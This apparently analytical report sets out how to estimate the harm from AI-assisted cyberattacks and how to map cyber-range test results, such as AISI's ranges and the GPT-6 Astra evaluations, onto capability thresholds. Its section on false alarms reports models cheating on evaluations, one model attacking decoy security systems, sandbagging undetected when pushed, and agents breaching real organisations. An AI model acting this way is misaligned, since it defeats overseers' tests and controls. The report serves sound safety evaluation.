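The paired scenarios test whether AI draws attackers towards bigger victims. In the ransomware models, the number of attackers targeting small firms rose with AI, while the number targeting large firms hardly changed. In the utility models, the number of attackers targeting large utilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones, especially at future levels of AI ability, but successful attacks on large utilities rose less.

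Murray and colleagues also split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. With the chance of success and the damage, that makes four factors, and no single one drove the increase in harm across all the scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though, and most of those numbers came from simulated experts.

### The $500 billion baseline

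Anterola and colleagues start from the total harm that cybercrime does without AI, which they put at about $500 billion a year. The figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with worldwide spending on security. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report their losses.

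Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. They adapted their attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5, from RAND's, but warn against treating the two scales as equivalent because theirs describes people who use AI against any victim, while RAND's describes people who steal model weights. The last column shows their estimate of what public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add.

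| Tier | Pathway | Baseline a year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AT1** | Phishing for logins | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| **AT1** | Off-the-shelf malware | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
| **AT2** | Business email fraud | $85 billion | $15 billion |
| **AT2** | Ransomware against smaller firms | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| **AT3** | Ransomware against large firms | $100 billion | $12 billion |
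| **AT3** | Data theft from large firms | $50 billion | $6 billion |
| **AT4** | Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations | $25 billion | $0.06 billion |
| **AT4** | Attacks through suppliers | $35 billion | $0.18 billion |
| **AT5** | Disruption of critical infrastructure | $18 billion | $0.01 billion |
| **AT5** | National-scale compromise | $12 billion | almost nothing |
| | **Total** | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

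In one example, ransomware against large firms has a baseline of 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and 60% of these succeed, which adds 3,000 break-ins and $12 billion in costs.

The 60% comes from a later AISI test of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a range the model completed in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. The range has no active defenders, so 60% is a generous estimate for an attack on a large firm. Anterola and colleagues also estimate this probability by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using values from Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware against small firms, and get 8.4%. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference. With the lower figure, the total added harm would be about $52 billion.

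The calculation also counts only the extra attempts that AI brings and omits any increase in existing attackers' success rates, which the general formula includes. It would therefore give zero for the worked example above, where attempts stay the same and success rises. If today's attackers also reached AI's success rates on the first six pathways, the total would be about $164 billion.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have little support. They call every parameter an "author-calibrated" prior for illustration, and they chose the ten baseline rows to sum to $500 billion. AT1 and AT2 account for $49.65 billion of the added harm, which they describe as a result of their modelling choices, not a finding. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help. If better defences cancelled half of the AT1 and AT2 harm, the total added harm would fall to about $43 billion.

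They stand behind one conclusion, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year across the whole range of baselines. Even with a $100 billion baseline, the increase is $13.6 billion. At the central baseline, the number of added attempts would have to be almost 70 times smaller to bring the increase down to $1 billion. That margin is wide, but nobody has measured the number of added attempts.

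### How the model is released

How much harm a model can do depends heavily on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues build the release factor s from five parts: the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, how often they escape detection, and leakage through theft or insiders. They multiply the first four and add the fifth. Suppose 10% of attackers get access, safeguards leave them 80% of the ability at half the speed, half go undetected, and leakage is 0.1%. Then s is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.001, or 2.1% of the exposure under public access.

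| Release | s for AT1 | s for AT3 | s for AT5 | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open weights, for anyone to download** | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| **Public online access** | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| **Public access with safety filters** | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| **Trusted customers only** | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| **Inside the company only** | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

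Open weights are riskier than public access because anyone can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Restricting access to trusted customers cuts exposure to AT1 attackers a thousandfold, since few of them would pass an identity check. It cuts exposure to AT5 attackers only about elevenfold, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. So each row of the grid needs its own release factor. A company that promised to keep novices out of well-defended networks could meet that promise by checking its customers' identities and still sell to a foreign intelligence service that uses a front company.

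All these factors are guesses too. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion. The trusted-customer estimate is well below that level, but the added harm would pass $1 billion if real exposure were a little over three times what Anterola and colleagues assume. They therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, using evidence about fake identities, stolen accounts and filters that users have bypassed. Labelling a service "trusted access" would not show that it meets the target.

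### A family of floors

Anterola and colleagues propose several minimum thresholds based on what a model can do, rather than on a dollar amount. The thresholds are helping with an operation of many steps, finding vulnerabilities by itself, and finally breaking into hardened targets from start to finish without human help. Each company could set stricter thresholds of its own.

A model crosses the lowest floor when it can complete AISI's range at all within a fixed computing budget. Anterola and colleagues prefer this test to a success rate such as 5% because a specific rate is easier to dispute and no model had completed the range before 2026. They say the floor would still apply even if the harm figures changed.

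Their statistical test lets a single lucky run decide the result, which it was meant to prevent. They compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the completion rate and apply the floor when its lower end is above zero, which happens whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to exceed a stated minimum, such as 5%, would prevent this, though they would have to justify the number.

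A common floor would have made a difference in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High, which required safeguards under the company's own framework. Mythos Preview completed the range more often, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the company restricted access voluntarily.

AI may already have passed the second floor for some software. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source programs. That result is weak evidence about whether a model can get through a company's defences, so they place finding flaws and completing an intrusion on separate floors.

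These floors share the main weakness of the named-cell rule. Under the same harm model, public access to an AI that never completes the range still adds about $49.9 billion in harm a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. That is nearly fifty times the $1 billion reference, yet such an AI falls below even the lowest floor. If the harm estimate is roughly right, the family needs another floor for help with ordinary crime.

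The harm model is more useful for choosing cells than as a trigger. In the worked example, the two columns add $61 million and $73 million, which are too close to rank given the uncertainty. A developer should therefore name both cells and set a success rate for each. It could publish its assumptions about attempts and losses, and revise its choice of cells when they change. A test of the cells would give a clear result even if people disagreed about the dollar estimates.

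### Legal markers of severe harm

The reference figure of $1 billion comes from California's Senate Bill 53. Anterola and colleagues describe the law as covering risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. They report the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. Jackson and colleagues quote a similar marker from the developer xAI's framework, of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

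The harm rule adds up the harm from a year of attacks, while SB 53's $1 billion marker applies to a single incident. Fifty thousand thefts of $20,000 come to $1 billion a year, but each one is far below the marker. The rare $50 billion attack described earlier is fifty times the marker but adds only $50 million to the yearly average. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that harm exceeds a given amount, which fits the law better.

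Linked attacks make the comparison harder. At $5 million each, 200 break-ins at SL3 companies cost $1 billion. If they all happened in one week through the same zero-day, a court might have to decide whether they were one incident or 200.

Measuring harm in money also leaves out deaths, the law's other marker. Murray and colleagues count only economic losses, for simplicity, though they note that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill. An attack that shuts down a hospital might cause a few million dollars in losses and kill more than 50 people. An analyst could put a price on each death, but that would add another disputed number, so it seems better to report deaths and dollars separately and act if either total is too high.

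### Who decides what harm is tolerable

SB 53's markers define how severe a harm must be but set no limit on how likely it may be. British nuclear regulation does both. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of such limits. This makes their safeguards hard to justify, since nobody has said how much risk they should remove.

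For now, developers mostly decide which cells mark danger. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the resulting definitions are still largely qualitative. The developers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn the revenue from a release while firms robbed in cyberattacks, and those firms' customers, bear most of the losses.

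Jackson and colleagues think developers, independent evaluators and oversight bodies will have to agree on the points at which a company halts development or restricts a release. Anterola and colleagues think no existing body has the power to enforce a minimum standard across all companies. They suggest the European Union's code of practice or a successor to SB 53 as possible ways to enforce one.

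Technical experts can supply most of the inputs, such as the success rate in a cell or the cost of a break-in, but they have no special authority on where to set the limit. An expert might estimate that a model adds $73 million a year in losses, but whether the model's benefits to other people justify those losses is a political question. A legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, is better placed to settle it than the company selling the model. It could follow the nuclear example and set two limits, for instance on the yearly chance that a model contributes to a $1 billion incident. A developer could not release a model above the higher limit, and for a model between the two it would have to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk as far as practical.

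## Testing a model against the grid

A developer that has chosen its danger cells must then test whether its model has reached them. Published test results usually include a success rate but not the cell it applies to, so an evaluator has to infer the attacker tier and the hardness rung from the details of the test.

### Assigning a result to a cell

The evaluator can do this in six steps:

1. **Record the human help.** The row is the weakest attacker tier that could have given the model the same help. If testers typed a short goal and then left the model alone, an amateur (OC1) could have done so too. If an expert chose which part of the system to attack, the result belongs in OC2 or above.
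2. **Grade the target.** The column is the target's hardness rung, with a note of where the attack started.
3. **Record the defenders.** Note who was watching, whether they could respond, and how long they took.
4. **Record the budget.** The money and time have to fit the row. An attack that cost $20,000 is not evidence about OC1, who has up to $1,000 and several days.
5. **Count attempts and successes.** State what counted as success, and calculate how uncertain the rate is.
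6. **Assign the cell**, and list what the result can't show.

The record should also include whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards. If so, the result applies to an attacker who has stolen the model or found a way around its refusals, and ordinary customers may get much less help.

A success in one cell is evidence about some of the others. A criminal syndicate can type the same prompt as an amateur, so every stronger tier can achieve at least what the amateur does. A model that breaks into a hard target should also manage an easier one of the same kind. A failure suggests that weaker attackers would fail too, as would attempts on harder targets. But an expert using a model might succeed where the model alone fails.

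### AISI's 32-step range

AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" gives the following record.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| **Human help** | Testers directed the model to attack, and it then worked alone |
| **Starting point** | Inside the network |
| **Target** | Small company network with a planted chain of weaknesses |
| **Defenders** | None, and no penalty for setting off alerts |
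| **Budget** | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| **Result** | 3 full completions in 10 attempts |

The result belongs in the cell for OC1 against H1, the lowest hardness rung, with the attacker already inside, because an amateur could have given this much help and nobody was reading the alerts. The budget of 100 million tokens probably fits OC1 too. In a later AISI test, 73 million tokens from a newer OpenAI model cost $168, and at that price 100 million would cost about $230.

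Three completions in ten attempts is a rough measurement, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts (26% to 88%). If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, and the May version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The record should therefore name the exact version of the model, because results can change without a new release.

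A professional hacker (OC2) has several weeks, far more than the 20 hours AISI estimates a human would need, so he could probably finish the range without AI, and the model would mainly save him time. An amateur has enough time but lacks the skill, so the uplift in this column is probably largest for OC1, although nobody has measured how amateurs do on the range without AI.

The range also leaves out initial access, the first part of a real attack. Anterola and colleagues treat it as a set of alternatives, any one of which is enough. Suppose phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 20% of the time. The attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the model then completes the rest 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 26% of the time. An evaluator who put 60% in the cell would report more than twice the true figure.

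### Why passive tests are running out

In June 2026, after AI agents had solved every challenge from its human trial, RAND argued that capture-the-flag challenges may be approaching saturation and that ranges made of passive, vulnerable systems may soon reach it too. A test is saturated when the best models pass it nearly every time, so its results no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

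In test theory, on the logistic curve used earlier to fill the grid, the information that one attempt gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. An evaluator would need about 25 times as many attempts at 99% as at 50% to estimate the model's ability equally precisely.

AISI's shorter hacking tasks had reached this point by May. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate the length of task at which models start to fail. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

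Saturation may also explain part of a dispute about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Equal scores near the top of a benchmark are weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

RAND's other reason for wanting active defenders is that AI may help them too, so a test that gives AI only to the attacker can overstate the danger. RAND acknowledges that tests with defenders cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

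A saturated test is still useful for a threshold. If a model breaks into H1 networks almost every time, the developer knows it has reached that cell, and a more precise measurement would change little. Saturation is a problem for the harder columns, where passive tests give only indirect evidence.

### Ranges with active defenders

Researchers have started to run the same attack with and without a defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set an AI attacker against three kinds of range. Without defenders, it captured 41% of the flags across eight scenarios on one platform and took full control of the professional and military-grade exercises.

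They then added AI defenders that tightened security settings, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. With the most effective of three defensive set-ups, the attacker's share of flags fell from 100% to zero on both a 6-machine and a 30-machine network. In an intelligence scenario, the attacker took none of the 16 machines instead of all of them. In an enterprise scenario, it still took about six machines instead of 11, at a third of the speed.

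These results suggest that a passive range can greatly overstate an attacker's chance against a defended target. But the defenders both hardened the target by tightening its settings and added active defence by watching and responding, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. On the platform with the 6- and 30-machine networks, sessions lasted only 60 minutes, which favours a defender who needs only to delay the attacker. Several of the researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in ranges or security AI.

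In their enterprise scenario, a smaller defender model, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker ten times faster than the leading model, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. "Defenders present" is therefore not enough for a record, which should also include how long the defenders took to contain the attack. Containment time is also the measure used to grade a security team in the hardness rungs.

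*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defences installed on the machines. Agents sometimes got past those defences by altering their attacks. But they missed hidden ways in and struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and their results varied a lot from run to run. They also left warning signals when facing defences, so a security team that read its alerts might have caught them.

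Avoiding detection is a separate skill from finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, lists avoiding detection as its own category in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*. The category covers working without triggering security products and leaving little evidence for investigators. A good test would therefore report both how often the model got in and how often it was detected.

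### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range so far. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant an attack path in it. The models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research network and had to find their own way to it.

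GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range was already saturated for the two newest models when AISI published the results.

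The row is fairly easy to assign. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful run took a median of $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Both are within OC1's budget and time, and the models worked without human help. But AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an amateur with an ordinary account would not have had the same model.

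The column is harder to assign because Zero Energy has very different grades on the four criteria of the hardness scale. Its separate research network and dedicated workstation for administrators resemble an H3 layout. Its software lacked updates issued from September 2026 onwards, so it may have been months out of date. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team or anyone else to respond to alerts, which is H1. Because the weakest criterion sets the overall grade, the range is formally H1, like "The Last Ones".

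That label is correct but doesn't show how much harder the new range was. Recording the result as "H1 overall, H3 layout, unwatched" would be better than putting it in the H3 column. If the presence of a security team doesn't help the models, their success rate without one is an upper limit on what the same set-up would achieve in a watched copy of the network.

The running times give a rough idea of how much monitoring would matter. An H3 team contains a test intruder within 24 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would finish before then, but GPT-6 Astra's would not. An H4 team needs at most one hour, and the fastest run took more than five. The comparison is crude because part of a run may be research that the victim cannot see, and a careful attacker could spread the visible steps over weeks. It also assumes that the team notices the attack.

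A misconfigured router in the range also let the models reach internal systems from the beginning, though without a login. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to separately test attacks that start outside and inside the network. Until then, the result is evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and advised organisations to address vulnerabilities within hours, not days. If that becomes normal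 practice, the grid's 2026 rungs, which allow three to 30 days, will soon need updating.

AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so it reported the success rate with AI but not without it. The rate without AI is probably close to zero for amateurs but might already be high for an intelligence agency.

AI agents also broke into the systems of real organisations during 2026, including in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, as the company acknowledged. These break-ins show that agents can breach some live targets, but not how hard those targets were. A grid needs both the hardness grade and the number of failed attempts.

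### Hardened software and the Astra decision

The five rungs don't grade widely used software as a target. Tests on such software matter most for OpenAI's decision, announced on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence.

| Test | Astra's result | How hard the target was |
|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench**: 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine | 100% | Normal release protections, but not a whole browser |
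| **Sandbox Bench**: 22 pieces of software that handle or contain untrusted code and data | 10 solved, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Inspired by OpenAI's internal systems, where further layers surround them |
| **Browser**, with experts supervising | Working attack on the official release after 29 + 12 hours | Official stable release |
| **Operating system**, with experts supervising | Full control within 12 hours | Hardened configuration, with the attacker already holding an ordinary account |
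| **FrontierCyber**, run by Irregular | 86 of 226 solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Real software and hardware; no success on "fully hardened" targets |

The two supervised tests are the strongest evidence that the targets were hardened. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. The first browser attack took 29 hours and worked on a version that turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. The experts then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. An amateur could have learned nearly everything in that request by seeing the attack fail on the public release.

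These results therefore belong in the OC1 row by skill, but the budget is uncertain because Astra ran at its highest effort with up to 64 subagents (copies that work in parallel), and the system card gives no price for the runs. If one run cost $5,000, the result would belong in the OC2 row, where the attacker has up to $10,000. Astra also had the source code, which an attacker can get for open-source software but usually not for a commercial product.

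Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of its seven hardest challenges. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's browser result may come from differences in testing. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, whereas Astra had web access in OpenAI's, and the budgets may have differed. The two testers may also mean different things by "hardened". A software scale based on how long skilled testers need to find a flaw would let readers compare their results.

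The evidence is good that Astra meets the first condition in OpenAI's threshold, zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems. It found new flaws in a browser and an operating system, and in Irregular's tests it also broke into phones and cloud databases. Whether this amounts to "many" systems and "all severity levels" is a matter of judgement. In September, the evidence was thinner for the second condition, new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish. Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, and only 52% at evading detection.

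Meeting one condition is enough, so the decision did not depend on the second. Zero Energy has since added evidence for the second condition, because GPT-6 Astra found its own techniques when given only a goal. But nobody was monitoring the simulated company, and the row for amateurs still has no test result for a well-run, monitored organisation at H3 or above. The September decision seems sound for software, but the evidence does not show that amateurs with Astra can break into banks.

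### False alarms and misses

A test gives a false alarm when it places a model in a cell that real attackers could not reach with that model, and a miss when it fails to place the model in a cell that they could reach.

Tests can raise false alarms when the target is too easy in ways the score doesn't reflect, such as a planted route or a free foothold. The model may also have already seen the answer. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different, publicly known flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspects that such memories inflated Astra's perfect score, so it built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days.

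Models can also cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. An evaluator who looks only at final scores could credit a model with defeating a target it had bypassed, so somebody has to read the records of successful runs.

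Tests can just as easily miss a capability. A low token limit can make a capable model fail, and AISI thinks that a better agent program, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on the Zero Energy results. A model can also fail for a reason unrelated to the skill under test. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the office network rather than in the industrial equipment. The developer could mistake that failure for evidence that the model is safe.

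A model might also hide its ability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to. This doesn't show that Astra hid anything in its cyber tests, but it weakens any claim of safety that rests on a low score alone.

End-to-end scores cause another kind of miss. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that they hide progress on the few steps that hold attackers back. Suppose an attack takes an expert ten days, eight of them spent finding a flaw. A model that finds the flaw in an hour but can't do anything else would score zero on a full range. The expert using it would finish in just over two days and could attack almost five times as many targets in the same time. Human uplift trials and separate scores for each stage of an attack can catch this.

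The number of attempts affects both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose a company has promised to act when its model gives an amateur a 20% chance of success in some cell, and it runs ten attempts and acts if any succeeds. A model whose true rate is 20% will fail all ten about 11% of the time, which is a miss. A model whose true rate is only 5% will succeed at least once about 40% of the time, which is a false alarm. If the company runs 30 attempts and acts on three or more successes, the miss rate falls to about 4% and the false alarm rate to about 19%. At $168 a run, 30 attempts would cost about $5,000, so cost is not a good reason to stop at ten. The company should also spread the attempts over several networks of the same hardness.

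A false alarm could deprive defenders of help, since OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work. A miss could give criminals the same help, and a developer can't take back a model once it has published the weights. It therefore seems reasonable to accept more false alarms for open-weight models than for an online service, which the developer can restrict the next day.

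### When no test exists for a cell

Most cells in the grid have no test. The gaps are largest where defenders are active and where the attack depends on bribery, physical entry or years of access. Developers need a rule for untested cells that doesn't treat the lack of a test as evidence of safety.

Results in one cell can give a first estimate for its neighbour. If a model succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts against a column, the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate is about 74%. On the illustrative curve used earlier, each step up in hardness divides the odds of success by about 4.5. Starting from 74%, that gives about 38% for the next column and about 12% for the one after. A company whose threshold is 20% in the next column should assume that the model has crossed it. The factor of 4.5 is invented, but the estimate gives the company a number to disprove.

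OpenAI followed a similar rule in August, when it strengthened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical. Under this rule, a developer presumes that a model has crossed a threshold until a test shows otherwise. Without a limit, developers would have to treat every new model as dangerous in every untested cell. They should therefore presume a crossing only where the model has a high success rate in the neighbouring easier cell.

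A developer that wants to claim a model has not reached a cell needs positive evidence. In 2024 AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, the part of a safety case that argues that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument needs tests that would have revealed the ability if it existed. If the model has not been tested in the cell or in a harder one, the accurate entry is "untested" rather than "not reached".

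Some missing tests are easier to build than they look. In July 2026 AISI described running several leading models against a copy of its research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. All the models found problems worth fixing. A bank or hospital could run a similar test on a copy of part of its network, defended by its usual security team, and share the success rates and response times with the developer. The hardness grade would then come from a real organisation, although few would want to publish the details.

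Software tests can't cover an attack that depends on bribing an employee or entering a building. For those cells, the developer can ask experts for a dated estimate and label it as such. For the other cells, it should start building the next test early. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so a company that waits until one column is saturated before building the next test will release models for months without knowing whether they have reached the next column.
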